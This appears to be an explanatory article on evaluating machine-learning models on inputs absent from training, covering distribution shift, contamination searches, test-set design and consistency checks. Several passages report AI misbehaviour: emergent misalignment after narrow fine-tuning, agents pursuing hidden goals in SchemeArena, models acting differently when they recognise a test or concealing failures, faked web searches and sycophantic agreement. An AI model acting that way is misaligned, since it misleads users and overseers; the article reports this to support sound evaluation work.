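# Measuring how a model handles inputs it never saw in training

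## What training loss measures and what it leaves open

A machine-learning model is a function that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output. Developers train it on a collection of examples by repeatedly adjusting the numbers in the function, called parameters, to reduce the model's average error on those examples. This average error is the training loss. People then use the model on inputs that were not in the collection. Researchers call success on these new inputs generalisation, and much of machine-learning theory is an attempt to explain it.

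An unseen input here is one that the model could plausibly receive in use, but that neither appeared in its training data nor closely resembles anything that did. Every developer already has the training loss, so a natural first question is how much we can learn from it about the way the model handles such inputs.

For $n$ examples, each an input $x_i$ with a correct output $y_i$, the training loss of a model $f$ is

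$$\hat{L}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(x_i),\, y_i\big),$$

where $\ell$ measures how bad the output $f(x_i)$ is when the correct one is $y_i$. Statisticians call this average the empirical risk. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of an online textbook on deep learning, sets it against the risk proper, the expected error over the whole population that the examples stand for. Nobody has the whole population, so developers minimise the average they can compute and hope that the other one follows.

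A language model predicts the next word (or fragment of a word) of a text by giving every candidate a probability. Its error on one prediction is $-\ln r$, where $r$ is the probability it gave to the word that came next. The error is measured in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. If the model gave the right word a probability of 100%, the error is 0. At 37% it is about 1 nat, and at 0.67% about 5.

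### Held-out loss and distribution shift

A model could reach a low training loss simply by storing the examples. To check for this, developers set some examples aside before training and compute the same average on those. A model that has only memorised its training examples does badly on this held-out loss. Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, call success on this test statistical generalisation, and their definition requires the test examples to come from the same distribution as the training examples. Held-out loss therefore measures only how well the model does on new examples from that distribution.

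Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, split the gap between a trained model and the best possible one into three errors. Approximation error arises because no setting of the parameters reproduces the ideal function, estimation error because developers train on a sample instead of the world, and optimisation error because the search for good parameters stops short of the minimum training loss. They take all three to be nonnegative, but optimisation error can be negative, since a search that stops early can find a model that does better in the world than the exact minimiser of the training loss. For unseen inputs, estimation error matters most. Held-out loss reveals the part of it that comes from having too few examples, but not the part that comes from drawing them from the wrong distribution, because the held-out examples come from that distribution too.

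The textbook describes a start-up that collected training data in the wrong place. The company was developing a blood test for a disease that mainly affects older men. Blood from healthy older men was hard to get, so it took its healthy samples from university students. According to the textbook, a classifier would separate the two groups almost perfectly by age, hormone levels and diet, but would be of little use on real patients. Testing it on held-out samples from the same students and patients would not have revealed the problem.

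Distribution shift is the general name for a difference between the source of the training data and the source of the inputs in use. Under covariate shift the inputs change while the right answer to each input stays the same; under label shift the mix of answers changes; under concept shift the right answer to the same input changes, as when doctors redefine a diagnosis. Unseen inputs are mostly an extreme case of covariate shift. For milder cases statisticians have a remedy, which is to give each training example the weight

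$$\beta(x) = \frac{p(x)}{q(x)},$$

where $q$ is the probability of the input in training and $p$ its probability in use. The remedy breaks down where $q(x)=0$ and $p(x)>0$. The weight would have to be infinite, and there is no example to attach it to.

Even a simple shift away from the training data can raise a model's error. In an experiment in *SSA* (2025), transformers (the architecture behind current language models) learned to infer a linear function from a few of its points, with the functions drawn at random from a standard normal distribution. Their error was low on new functions from that distribution but climbed steeply as the spread widened. Results on one shifted test set also may not predict results on another. Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, followed two families of language models through fine-tuning (further training on a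 narrower task), scored them on several shifted test sets and removed the part of each score explained by performance on the original task. Whether the remainders rose and fell together across test sets depended on the model.

### Two rules that fit the same data

A small example shows how two models can share a loss and still differ. The task is to turn an English statement into a yes-or-no question, and Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, used it to study what small transformers learn. One training statement is "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait." The correct question is "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" Two rules produce it:

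- move the first auxiliary verb to the front;
- move the auxiliary verb of the main clause to the front.

In this sentence the first auxiliary is also the main one, and the experimenters chose only training questions with this property. A model that applies the first-auxiliary rule therefore has the same training loss as one that applies the main-clause rule. Their held-out loss is also the same, because the held-out questions share the property.

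The two rules give different questions for the statement "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move." The main-clause rule gives "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" The first-auxiliary rule gives "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?", which is ungrammatical. Statements with this structure are ordinary, and any user might type one.

Suppose the training data had contained such a sentence once in every million inputs and, for simplicity, that each input counts as one prediction. If the model with the wrong rule gives the correct first word a probability of 0.67%, the error adds 5 nats to the loss on that input and $5 \times 0.000001 = 0.000005$ to the average. A loss of 2 becomes 2.000005. An improvement of 0.00001 nats on half of the other inputs would cancel this increase, so a model can acquire the fault without any change in its average loss. Training minimizes the same average, and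 removing the fault would reduce it by only 0.000005. Yet a service that answers 100 million queries a day with the same mix of inputs would receive the sentence about 100 times a day.

An input with probability zero adds nothing to the expected loss. Reizinger and colleagues illustrate this with an artificial language whose sentences consist of some number of *a*s followed by the same number of *b*s. No sentence begins with *abaa*, so what a model would write after *abaa* doesn't affect its loss. In their experiments, three models with the same minimal test loss completed such openings very differently. They also prove a result about very rare inputs and in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples given in the prompt. For a certain class of training distributions that support this ability, they construct a model that lacks it but whose expected loss is arbitrarily close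 to the minimum. The construction changes the model's probabilities only on a few long prompts, and longer prompts count less in the average loss.

This result shows that a model can have a low loss and still be bad, but not that training will find such a model.

### Inductive bias

Inductive bias is whatever leads training to one function that fits the data rather than another. *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute, lists several sources of this bias, including the optimiser (the procedure that changes the parameters), the architecture, the order of the training data and how text is split into fragments. Maier and colleagues add a general preference for simple solutions, which often helps but sometimes leads the model to learn the wrong feature. For example, a model trained to recognise insects may learn to recognise foliage instead, because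 the insects in its training photographs sat on leaves.

*Transformers Generalize Linearly* (2021) tested this bias with the two question rules and found that transformers overwhelmingly moved the first auxiliary. On sentences that separate the rules, their median accuracy on the first word was 0.03%, and it hardly varied with the random numbers from which training started. Qin and colleagues later found that this preference depends on what else is in the training data and is not a fixed property of the architecture. They left the question examples unchanged and added a second task, in which the model copies statements. When the copied statements had a clause in the middle ("my unicorn who doesn't sing does move"), most models applied the main-clause rule to questions. Without such statements, none of the models from 50 random starts did. With some mixtures of data, the rule a model learned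 depended on the random start. Accuracy on the kind of question used in training was 100% throughout. These were tiny models with a vocabulary of 72 words, and a large language model has been trained on more than enough sentences to settle which rule is right. But in large models too, material with no bearing on the measured task can decide how a model treats unseen inputs.

Something similar happens in models of practical size. Fine-tuning a chat model on narrowly harmful material, such as insecure code, can make it give harmful answers to unrelated remarks like "I am bored". This effect is called emergent misalignment. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on several such datasets, including risky financial advice, and had other language models grade their answers to general questions. In most cases, the answers got worse as the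 loss on the narrow data fell, and changing the learning schedule did not produce clearly better answers at the same loss. The loss therefore carried information about behaviour on unseen inputs, but a developer who watched only the loss would have thought training was going well. The general questions were needed to show that lower loss tended to accompany worse answers.

### How often, how badly, and whether the answers cohere

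Beyond the loss, a tester can ask three questions about unseen inputs, each of which needs a different measure. The first is how often the model fails. This is measured by the failure rate, the share of inputs from a stated source on which the model does what it should not. Testers estimate it by drawing inputs from the source and counting failures or, when failures are too rare to appear in a sample, by extrapolating from cases where the model comes close to failing. The source must be reported with the rate because the rate depends on it. For example, a model that always moves the first auxiliary has a failure rate of 0% on questions like those in training and 100% on sentences like the one about the unicorn that doesn't sing.

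To measure how badly a model can fail, a person or a second model searches for the input that does the most damage, which a random sample will usually miss. In games, the resulting measure is exploitability, the extra gain that a perfectly adapted opponent can extract. A failure rate would count every error once, although AISI's examples of errors in medicine range from a typing mistake in a discharge note to a recommended dose a hundred times too high.

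The severity of a failure also depends on its kind. *2-D Robustness* (Mikulik, 2019) separates a model that breaks in a new situation from one that stays competent but pursues an objective its developers did not intend. Mikulik thinks the second failure is generally more dangerous, so for some systems he would prefer a model that becomes confused in new situations. A drop in an ordinary test score doesn't show which failure occurred, and Mikulik conceded that he had no obvious way to measure competence and objective separately.

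A tester can check whether a model's answers are consistent without knowing any of the correct answers, which is especially useful when correct answers are hard to obtain or do not yet exist. Consistency checks compare answers to inputs whose known relation determines how the correct answers must be related. Self-prediction tests compare a model's predictions of its own behavior in a situation with its actual behavior there. If two answers contradict each other, at least one is wrong, but consistent answers can also be wrong. The first-auxiliary model is perfectly consistent, yet it is wrong on every sentence where the two rules give different results. A consistency check would be more likely to catch a model that applies one rule to some sentences and the other rule to nearly identical ones.

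### When low loss is good evidence

None of this makes the loss worthless. If the right answer to each input stays the same, and no input is more than $B$ times as common in use as in training, the weights given earlier yield a guarantee for any error measure that is never negative:

$$\mathbb{E}_{p}[\ell] = \mathbb{E}_{q}\!\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,\ell\right] \le B\;\mathbb{E}_{q}[\ell].$$

Held-out loss estimates the expected loss on the training source, and the expected loss in use is at most $B$ times that expected loss. With $B=3$, a low held-out loss is strong evidence that the loss in use will also be low. The guarantee weakens as use moves away from training. If a user sends only the sentence that made up one input in a million, $B$ is a million, and the 0.000005 from the earlier example becomes 5.

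Held-out data can also stop resembling a model's inputs once the model is in use. One example in the textbook is a hypothetical lender whose model associates Oxford shoes with repayment and sneakers with default. Once the lender acts on this, customers notice, and soon everyone applies in Oxfords without being any more likely to repay. The held-out loss was accurate when it was computed, but it doesn't measure the model's error on these later applicants.

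The other condition is that no single error does much harm. An average is the right summary when the harms from errors simply add up and none of them is large. A phone keyboard that suggests the next word meets this condition, because a bad suggestion wastes only a moment of the user's time. AISI's agenda covers uses that don't meet it, such as medicine, law and policy-making. Some proposed training methods come with a proof that the model will be honest in all but a fraction $\varepsilon$ of cases. An $\varepsilon$ of one in a thousand would be excellent for the keyboard, but for a system in which one dishonest answer could cause large-scale harm, it is an open problem in the agenda whether anything can limit what the model is able to do in the remaining cases.

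## Choosing plausible inputs the model has not seen

A failure rate holds only for the source of its inputs, so much of the work in testing a model on unseen inputs comes before anyone runs the model. A tester can build the test set in six steps:

1. Write down what the model is for, who will use it and over what period.
2. Divide that use into categories of situation and give each category a weight.
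3. Collect candidate inputs for every category, from more than one source.
4. Compare the candidates with the training data, as far as access allows, and drop those that match.
5. Have people read a sample and reject what no user would send.
6. Write down the correct behaviour for each remaining input, or a rule for grading it, and set some inputs aside for retesting the model after repairs.

Testers set the weights and grading rules before the first run because, once they have seen the results, they may choose weights and rules that make the model look better, even without meaning to.

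The candidates in step 3 can come from five sources: categories that developers kept out of training, transformations of known inputs, texts written by another model, records of real use, and the tested model's predictions of where it might fail.

### Withheld categories

Developers can keep a whole category of input out of training, then test the model on that category and know that it is new. An early example is Unforeseen Attack Robustness (UAR), a metric for image classifiers that OpenAI published in August 2019. An adversarial attack alters a photograph so that a person still recognises the object but the classifier doesn't. The usual defence is adversarial training, which means training on attacked images. Most researchers at the time tested the defended model on the same few types of attack. OpenAI's *Testing robustness against unforeseen adversaries* (2019) proposed testing it on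 types left out of training.

The accompanying paper, by Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), defines the score of a model $M$ against an attack $A$ as

$$\mathrm{UAR}(A) = 100 \times \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6} \mathrm{Acc}(A, \varepsilon_k, M)}{\sum_{k=1}^{6} \mathrm{ATA}(A, \varepsilon_k)}.$$

Here $\varepsilon_1,\dots,\varepsilon_6$ are six sizes of distortion, $\mathrm{Acc}$ is the model's accuracy on images attacked at that size, and $\mathrm{ATA}$ is the best accuracy achieved by adversarial training against $A$. If $\mathrm{Acc}$ averages 20% and $\mathrm{ATA}$ averages 80%, the model scores 25. A score near 100 means the model does about as well as one trained against that attack.

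The range of distortion sizes tested can affect whether a model looks robust. One model seemed robust to an attack that warped images slightly but failed when the warping was stronger. Kang and colleagues start the range where a specially trained model does almost as well as on clean images. They end it where that model's accuracy falls below 25% or where people can no longer tell what the image shows, so the upper limit is also a check on plausibility.

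They trained 48 models against eight types of attack on 100 classes of photograph. Their summary score averages UAR over six types, including artificial fog, artificial snow and warping. The table compares this average with the score on the most commonly studied attack, $L_\infty$, which may change every pixel value by up to a fixed limit. The $L_2$ attack limits the total change to the image instead.

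| Training | UAR against $L_\infty$ | Mean UAR, six other attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| Against $L_\infty$, limit 4 | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| Against $L_\infty$, limit 16 | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| Against $L_\infty$, limit 32 | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| Against $L_2$, limit 2400 | 79.6 | 50.7 |

Raising the $L_\infty$ limit from 4 to 16 improved the score on the familiar attack but lowered it on the others. A tester who used only the familiar attack would have judged the model with the limit of 16 more robust. Training against $L_\infty$ and $L_2$ together took twice the computation of $L_2$ training and raised the best average only from 50.7 to 50.9.

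The attacks were new to the defence, but the testers had invented or chosen all of them, and an attacker might invent something unlike any of the six. The suite also stops measuring performance on unforeseen attacks once developers train on it, which Kang and colleagues advise against. Kaufmann and colleagues later proposed a set of 18 attacks, according to *Towards Resilience Against Adversarial Examples* (2024). Setting up the test took most of the computation, because Kang and colleagues had to train many models to obtain the reference accuracies. Anyone who reuses those accuracies needs only six evaluations per attack.

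For language models, the larger obstacle is controlling the training data. A developer can leave a category of inputs out of fine-tuning, but can hardly guarantee that pretraining data taken from much of the web contains no examples of it. Outside testers cannot withhold data from either stage.

### Transformed inputs and inputs written by models

A tester without that control can start from an input whose correct treatment is clear and change it. *PatchBench* (2026), a test of repairs to language models, takes a harmful request that a model wrongly answered and has another model write 29 variants. Nineteen keep the harmful purpose: ten paraphrases, two translations, and seven changes of punctuation, case, spelling or grammar. The other ten are harmless requests, which check whether the repaired model now refuses too much. Variants like these are very easy to make, and the tester can tell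 the correct response from how each one was made. Most are too close to the original to count as unseen inputs, but they are useful after a repair because it may work only on nearby prompts.

A deeper transformation keeps the underlying problem but replaces its setting and wording. *Evaluating Interactive Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) turns the points of an abstract network into patients in a chain of infection, without changing the correct solution. If a model solves the abstract version but fails the medical one, its skill depends on how the problem is presented. The method doesn't cover kinds of problems for which the tester had no starting example.

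Another language model can write thousands of inputs from scratch, including situations too rare or too dangerous to wait for, but making them believable is difficult. *SchemeArena* (2026), which tests whether AI agents pursue hidden goals, had a model score 200 of its scenarios from 1 to 4 on whether the task could be carried out as described and whether the situation fitted real-world practice. The average was 3.21, and people scored 40 scenarios in the same way. Many scenarios could still be implausible with that average, so a tester who wants a filter needs to drop each low-scoring scenario. A judge model may also have the same biases about what people ask for as the model that wrote the inputs.

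Giving the writer of test inputs material from real deployments helps more than asking the writer to be realistic. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, publishes a tool called Petri, in which an auditor model invents a situation and plays the user through a long conversation. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios and measures to keep the tested model from noticing the test. In later work on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, researchers gave the auditor real system prompts (the standing instructions that a deployed model receives), tool definitions and code. Its audits then won 32.8% of realism comparisons, up from 4.6% but still well short of parity. *Improving audit realism with inference time compute* describes an addition that needs fewer resources, which is to put the auditor's messages through rounds of criticism and revision. Combined with a real coding environment,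 this tripled the win rate.

Testers can also ask the model to predict situations in which it will go wrong. This takes a few queries, plus a run of each situation to check whether the failure occurs, and it may turn up cases that no tester would have thought of. It misses failures that the model cannot report or conceals. *Eliciting bad contexts*, a proposal to extract such situations even from an unwilling model, says that no method yet works. Testers can also search automatically for text that triggers a behaviour, but *ContextBench*, a benchmark for such searches, found that current methods struggle to trigger the behaviour while keeping the text fluent.

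### Real and simulated use

Messages from records of real use don't need to be checked for plausibility, because users actually sent them. The largest published test of this kind is reported in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026). The OpenAI team took users' conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. A grading model then checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The team analysed about 1.3 million conversations across four releases, and for GPT-5.4 they finalised their predictions before looking at the figures from actual use.

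For kinds of misbehaviour whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between releases, the simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly 84% of the time. On the subset where Williams and colleagues could compare it with a collection of prompts that had caused trouble before, the simulation was right 92% of the time and the collection 54%. Overall, though, the simulation was about as accurate as assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave at the same rate as its predecessor, since many of the rates had hardly changed. Its largest error was for using the browser as a calculator while appearing to search the web, where it predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and the actual figure was 35.2. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulated and the real software environment. Without those differences, using old conversations would have put the predictions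 off by a factor of at most about 2.5.

Replayed conversations are also harder for models to recognise as tests. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts, it labelled 98.9% to 100% of those from conventional tests as evaluations, but only 5.38% of real conversations. The rate for replayed conversations was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate for real ones. A model may behave differently when it recognises a test, and inputs that are so easily recognised as tests are probably not much like what users send.

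However, this evidence is a weaker test of unseen inputs than it looks, because the conversations came from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and the main text reports no check that the new models had not trained on them. Using only conversations from after training ended would rule out direct copying, but it would not make the content new. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, replayed about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, and 3% of these consisted of a single greeting. Models have seen such greetings many times in training, even if a particular one was typed after training ended. Testers who use recent conversations therefore still have to pick out those that contain something new, such as a product launched last month. The end of training can also be hard to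 date, because developers often keep fine-tuning a model after its main training run.

The main drawback is the need for private records, which in practice only the developer has. WildChat is free, but predictions made from it were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for predictions from recent private conversations. It dates from April 2023 to May 2024, so current models may well have trained on it. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations also had at most two user messages. Sheahan and Carroll found errors about 37 times larger for misbehaviour involving tool use than for other kinds.

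When an agent acts on outside systems, a replay also has to simulate those systems. Williams and colleagues did this using about 120,000 records of OpenAI employees working with a coding agent. One model invented the tools' responses, and another tried to pick the real transcript from a pair. The second model mistook the simulated transcript for the real one 11.6% of the time at first, and 49.5% once the simulator had the original conversation, a copy of the code, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes a more modest version for customer-service agents, with simulated customers. A batch of 100 conversations took under ten minutes, but keeping the simulated tools consistent with the real ones took most of the engineering effort. Tools that could make changes returned invented responses, so the simulation could not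 test what happens when an agent actually alters a customer's account.

### Checking that an input is unseen

The simplest check is to search for overlapping *n*-grams, which are runs of *n* consecutive words or tokens (the words and word fragments that a model reads). *MixtureVitae* (2025), an open training dataset, describes a typical procedure. Its developers convert the questions in each benchmark (a published set of test questions) to lower case, remove common words such as "the", and index every run of 13 tokens. They delete runs that come from standard exam instructions or that also occur in the benchmark's own training questions, then scan the training documents for the remaining runs.

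The search finds copies but misses rewordings. A question about a train that leaves at noon may share no long run of words with the same question about a bus that departs at midday. The search also misses very short inputs, such as "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", which has seven words and so contains no run of 13. Searching for shorter runs finds more copies but also matches phrases that are the same by chance. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, used runs of eight tokens and states that the search won't find a paraphrased or translated question. It found matches in at most 0.026% of the documents in any part of its data.

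The share of training documents that overlap with a benchmark is the wrong figure to look at, because a few documents can match many test questions. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a search for similar meaning as well as similar wording, with a model judging each candidate. The developers removed about 0.09% of their post-training examples, which matched 6.0% of the questions in the 30 benchmarks they checked.

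A search for similar meaning relies on embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The usual measure of closeness between two lists $u$ and $v$ is cosine similarity,

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert},$$

which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and near 0 when they have nothing in common. The developers of a security model, in *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (2025), treated training texts with a similarity between 0.75 and 0.95 to a test question as possible paraphrases, and left closer matches to the text search. Such thresholds don't carry over from one embedding model to another.

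The best evidence on how these checks perform comes from *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026). They searched the public training data of a model called Olmo 3 for semantic duplicates, meaning training examples that differ from a test question in wording but teach the model how to solve it. They embedded all of the post-training data and 1% of the pretraining data, about 260 gigabytes of text, which took eight high-end processors two days. All the problems in MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, had at least one semantic duplicate, and so did 75.9% of the harder problems from CodeForces, a programming-contest site. No single filter that developers commonly use removed more than 6.5% of these duplicates.

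Embedding searches return some pairs that aren't duplicates. Among the closest matches, 60% to 85% of the pairs with a similarity above 0.8 were duplicates, but hardly any of the least similar pairs were, so someone still has to read the candidates. Spiesberger and colleagues used another model for this, but it missed up to 30.4% of one kind of duplicate. Both kinds of search also need the training data, which most developers of leading models don't publish.

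An outside tester can instead invent the content, such as a country with its own tax law, a board game with new rules, or a company that doesn't exist. Training documents can't contain facts the tester has just made up, but the form of the problem may still be familiar. MuSR is a benchmark of reasoning puzzles set in invented stories, and Spiesberger and colleagues found no duplicates of it in the Olmo data they searched. They then fine-tuned three models on 10,000 examples, including 500 that were new versions of half of the MuSR puzzles. On the other half, which had different characters and facts, these models scored 10 to 11 percentage points higher than models fine-tuned without the 500, although for Olmo part of the gap arose because the comparison model had got worse. Inventing facts therefore prevents a model from recalling them, but training on the same type of puzzle can still raise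 its score.

Spiesberger and colleagues also recommend testing the model on a second benchmark from the same field, which requires only scores and no access to the data. If the model improves on only one benchmark, it has probably learned something specific to that benchmark. A good second benchmark is hard to find, as their own attempt shows. On the one they paired with MuSR, the model scored close to chance both before and after.

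These difficulties arise because it is unclear what "in distribution" means for text. For photographs of 100 kinds of object, a tester can at least name the collection that the training data came from. A model trained on much of the web has been trained on text about nearly every topic, but on hardly any of the possible messages of some length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{94}$ possible messages of 20 tokens. Whether an input counts as unseen therefore depends on whether the tester compares wording or topic. The weights $p(x)/q(x)$ from the previous section can't settle this, because nobody knows the probability $q(x)$ of a given message in training. The model's own probability for the message could replace $q(x)$, but that would only define an unfamiliar input as one to which the model assigns a low probability.

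Distance from the training data doesn't settle whether an input is out of distribution either, because it depends on which differences count. The statement about the unicorn that doesn't sing is close to the training statements in vocabulary and subject, but two rules that agreed on all of those statements give different answers for it. Training on similar texts can also have little effect. When Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo on the non-duplicate texts closest to the MuSR puzzles, its score barely changed. A tester can report whether an input's wording, facts or type of problem is new, and which search supports that claim, instead of calling the input out of distribution.

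### Plausibility and weights

Testers need a definition of plausibility that two people could apply and get similar answers. One workable rule is that an input is plausible if the tester can describe who would send it, through what channel and for what purpose, within the use written down in step 1. The sender may be malicious or mistaken, and questions outside the model's job can qualify. *Ontology-Based Contextual AI Evaluations (OB-CAIE) Methodology* (2026), a proposal for documenting tests, excludes prompts outside a system's declared range of use, except in tests of whether the system declines them.

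A mechanical alternative is to filter inputs by perplexity, the exponential of a language model's average error per token. An average error of 2 nats gives a perplexity of about 7.4, and gibberish scores far higher. A limit on perplexity would remove most of the nonsense that automatic searches produce. But low-perplexity text resembles the training data, so a strict limit would also remove inputs the test is meant to contain, such as the misspellings, mixed languages and pasted error logs that real users send.

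Once the test set is complete, the score still depends on how much each category counts. If category $k$ makes up a share $w_k$ of expected use and the model fails on a fraction $r_k$ of its inputs, the overall failure rate is

$$R = \sum_k w_k\, r_k .$$

Suppose half of a 1,000-input test covers ordinary requests and half covers a rare category that makes up 1% of use, and the model fails on 1% of the first half and 10% of the second. The plain average is 5.5%. The failure rate in use is $0.99 \times 1\% + 0.01 \times 10\% = 1.09\%$. Filling half the test with rare cases was sensible, because sampling in proportion to use would have produced only about ten of them, but reporting the plain average would overstate the failure rate in use by a factor of about five.

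Weights can also represent harm. When *OB-CAIE* measures coverage, the share of a system's requirements that a test has examined, it gives more weight to requirements with more serious consequences. Its rule that two figures are comparable only if they refer to the same declared range of use also applies to failure rates. Frequency and harm are best kept in separate scores, since a single number that combines them could mean either many small failures or a few serious ones.

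The frequencies for unseen inputs are partly guesses, because there is no record of situations that have never come up. Even recorded frequencies go out of date. Williams and colleagues found that rates of misbehaviour often varied more over time within one model than from one model to the next, though changes to the system's instructions during that time may explain some of the variation.

The guesses can change which of two models scores higher. Kang and colleagues weight their six attacks equally, which gives ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, 13.2 and the much smaller SqueezeNet 12.8. But SqueezeNet handles fog better, scoring 20.1 against 15.8. For a camera in a foggy harbour, a tester might give fog half the weight and each of the other attacks a tenth. SqueezeNet then leads by 15.7 to 14.3. Neither set of weights is wrong, and publishing the score for each category lets readers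 apply the weights that fit their own use.

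## Checking a model's answers against each other

A tester who doesn't know the right answers can still find errors by asking a model several related questions and checking whether its answers are consistent. This is useful for forecasts about 2035, which can't be verified until then, and for chess programs that beat every human player, whose moves people can't mark as right or wrong. Suppose a model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the next football World Cup and a 40% chance of getting past the group stage. A team can't win the tournament without getting past the group stage, so the second probability should be at least as high as the first. The tester therefore knows before any match is played that at least one of the two answers is wrong.

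Questions about the future also make good unseen inputs. The training data may contain other people's forecasts, but not the outcome.

### From a contradiction to an error

The football example comes, slightly altered, from Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, who turned the idea into a general test. The tester needs two relations. $P$ is a relation among inputs $x_1,\dots,x_n$ that a person can verify, such as "event 1 cannot happen unless event 2 does". $Q$ is a relation among answers, such as "the probability of event 1 is no higher than that of event 2". The tester picks them so that, whenever $P$ holds among the inputs, $Q$ holds among the true answers $y_1,\dots,y_n$, whatever those are:

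$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n) \;\Rightarrow\; Q(y_1,\dots,y_n).$$

A model $f$ is consistent with respect to $(P,Q)$ if the same implication holds for its own outputs on all inputs:

$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n) \;\Rightarrow\; Q\big(f(x_1),\dots,f(x_n)\big).$$

Suppose the tester finds inputs for which $P$ holds, but the model's outputs don't satisfy $Q$. The true answers do satisfy $Q$, so at least one output is wrong, though the tester can't tell which from this alone. One such case proves the model inconsistent, but proving it consistent would require checking every set of related inputs, which is impractical for most relations.

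Fluri and colleagues mainly use relations between answers that hold without exception, so that every violation is a real error, and accept that they will miss some errors this way. A tester who also uses relations that usually hold will find more suspicious cases, but someone then has to check each one.

### Chess, forecasting and law

The first results with this framework date from 2023, and developers have long since replaced the models tested, except perhaps the one for chess. Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays far better than any person, scores a position from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win). In a position without pawns or castling, rotating or reflecting the board doesn't affect the game, so the score should stay the same. In 200,000 random positions of this kind, Leela's scores differed by more than 0.05 in 20.2% of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%. Large contradictions were rare but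 could decide a game. In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After Black made that move, the estimate fell to 0%.

Letting Leela search eight times as many positions before answering reduced the number of failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6. Fluri and colleagues also tried replacing random sampling with a genetic algorithm that repeatedly altered positions to increase the disagreement between answers. The share of positions with a difference above 0.75 rose from 0.01% to between 0.08% and 0.2%, while the share above 0.05 fell from 15% to about 9%. The algorithm was better at finding severe contradictions, but only the random sample could be used to estimate how often contradictions occur.

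For forecasting, they put 380 questions, in 1,220 variants, to GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4. They tested four relations:

- the probabilities of an event and its negation must add up to 1;
- paraphrases of a question must get the same probability;
- some quantities can move in only one direction, so the predicted world record for the men's 100 metres can't get slower from one year to a later one;
- by Bayes' rule, $\Pr(A\mid B)\Pr(B)$ must equal $\Pr(B\mid A)\Pr(A)$.

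The table gives the share of question sets on which the violation exceeded 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Relation | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Paraphrase | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| One direction only | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% |

GPT-4 did much better on the simple relations but only slightly better on Bayes' rule. Prompting it to write out the opposite question and answer both together reduced its negation failures from 10.9% to 2.9% but raised its paraphrase failures from 12.5% to 17.3%, so passing one check is weak evidence that a model will pass another.

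In a legal test, Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-3.5-turbo to decide on bail for 1,560 real suspects, then worsened or improved each criminal record and asked again. For 78 suspects (5%), the model refused bail on the original record but did not refuse it on a worse one. They also tested a separate model that predicted whether a case involved a human-rights violation. Rewording one randomly chosen fact rarely changed its verdict, but when they reworded the fact the model weighted most heavily, half of its "no violation" verdicts changed to "violation".

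### One function for many checks

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *It's Time to Optimize for Self-Consistency*, generalise the test to models that answer in free text and may answer the same question differently each time. They define a consistency function $\phi$, which takes a set of inputs and outputs and returns a higher number the better the outputs fit together. Its simplest form is

$$\phi(x_{1:n},y_{1:n}) = \mathbf{1}\big[R(x_{1:n}) \rightarrow S(y_{1:n})\big] - 1,$$

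where $y_{1:n}$ now stands for the model's outputs and $R$ and $S$ correspond to $P$ and $Q$. The bracket equals 1 if the implication inside is true and 0 if it is false, so $\phi$ is 0 for a consistent set and −1 for a contradiction. The measure of the model is the average of $\phi$ over sampled outputs. An average of −0.1 means that 10% of the samples contain a contradiction.

An implication is true whenever its first half is false, so unrelated inputs also score 0. A test full of unrelated inputs would therefore make any model look consistent. To avoid this, the tester should average only over sets for which $R$ holds.

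One common family of checks tests for an invariance, a change $g$ to the input that should leave the output the same, so that $f(g(x)) = f(x)$. Pres and colleagues illustrate it with sycophancy, the tendency of chat models to agree with the user. One user writes that the flavour enhancer MSG is safe, another writes that it is harmful, and each asks the model to confirm. A model that agrees with both violates the invariance because its position on MSG changes with the user's, though someone who read only one of the conversations might notice nothing wrong.

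An equivariance is a change to the input that should change the output in a known way. If $g$ is the change to the input and $g'$ is the change to the output, the model $f$ should satisfy $f(g(x)) = g'(f(x))$. Negating a forecasting question should turn a probability $p$ into $1-p$. Pres and colleagues use the example of a model trained to accept the new statement that Meiji was the last emperor of modern Japan. The model should then reject the claim that the Meiji era fell in Japan's feudal period. Their rule is that if two statements contradict each other, the model's verdicts on them must contradict each other too.

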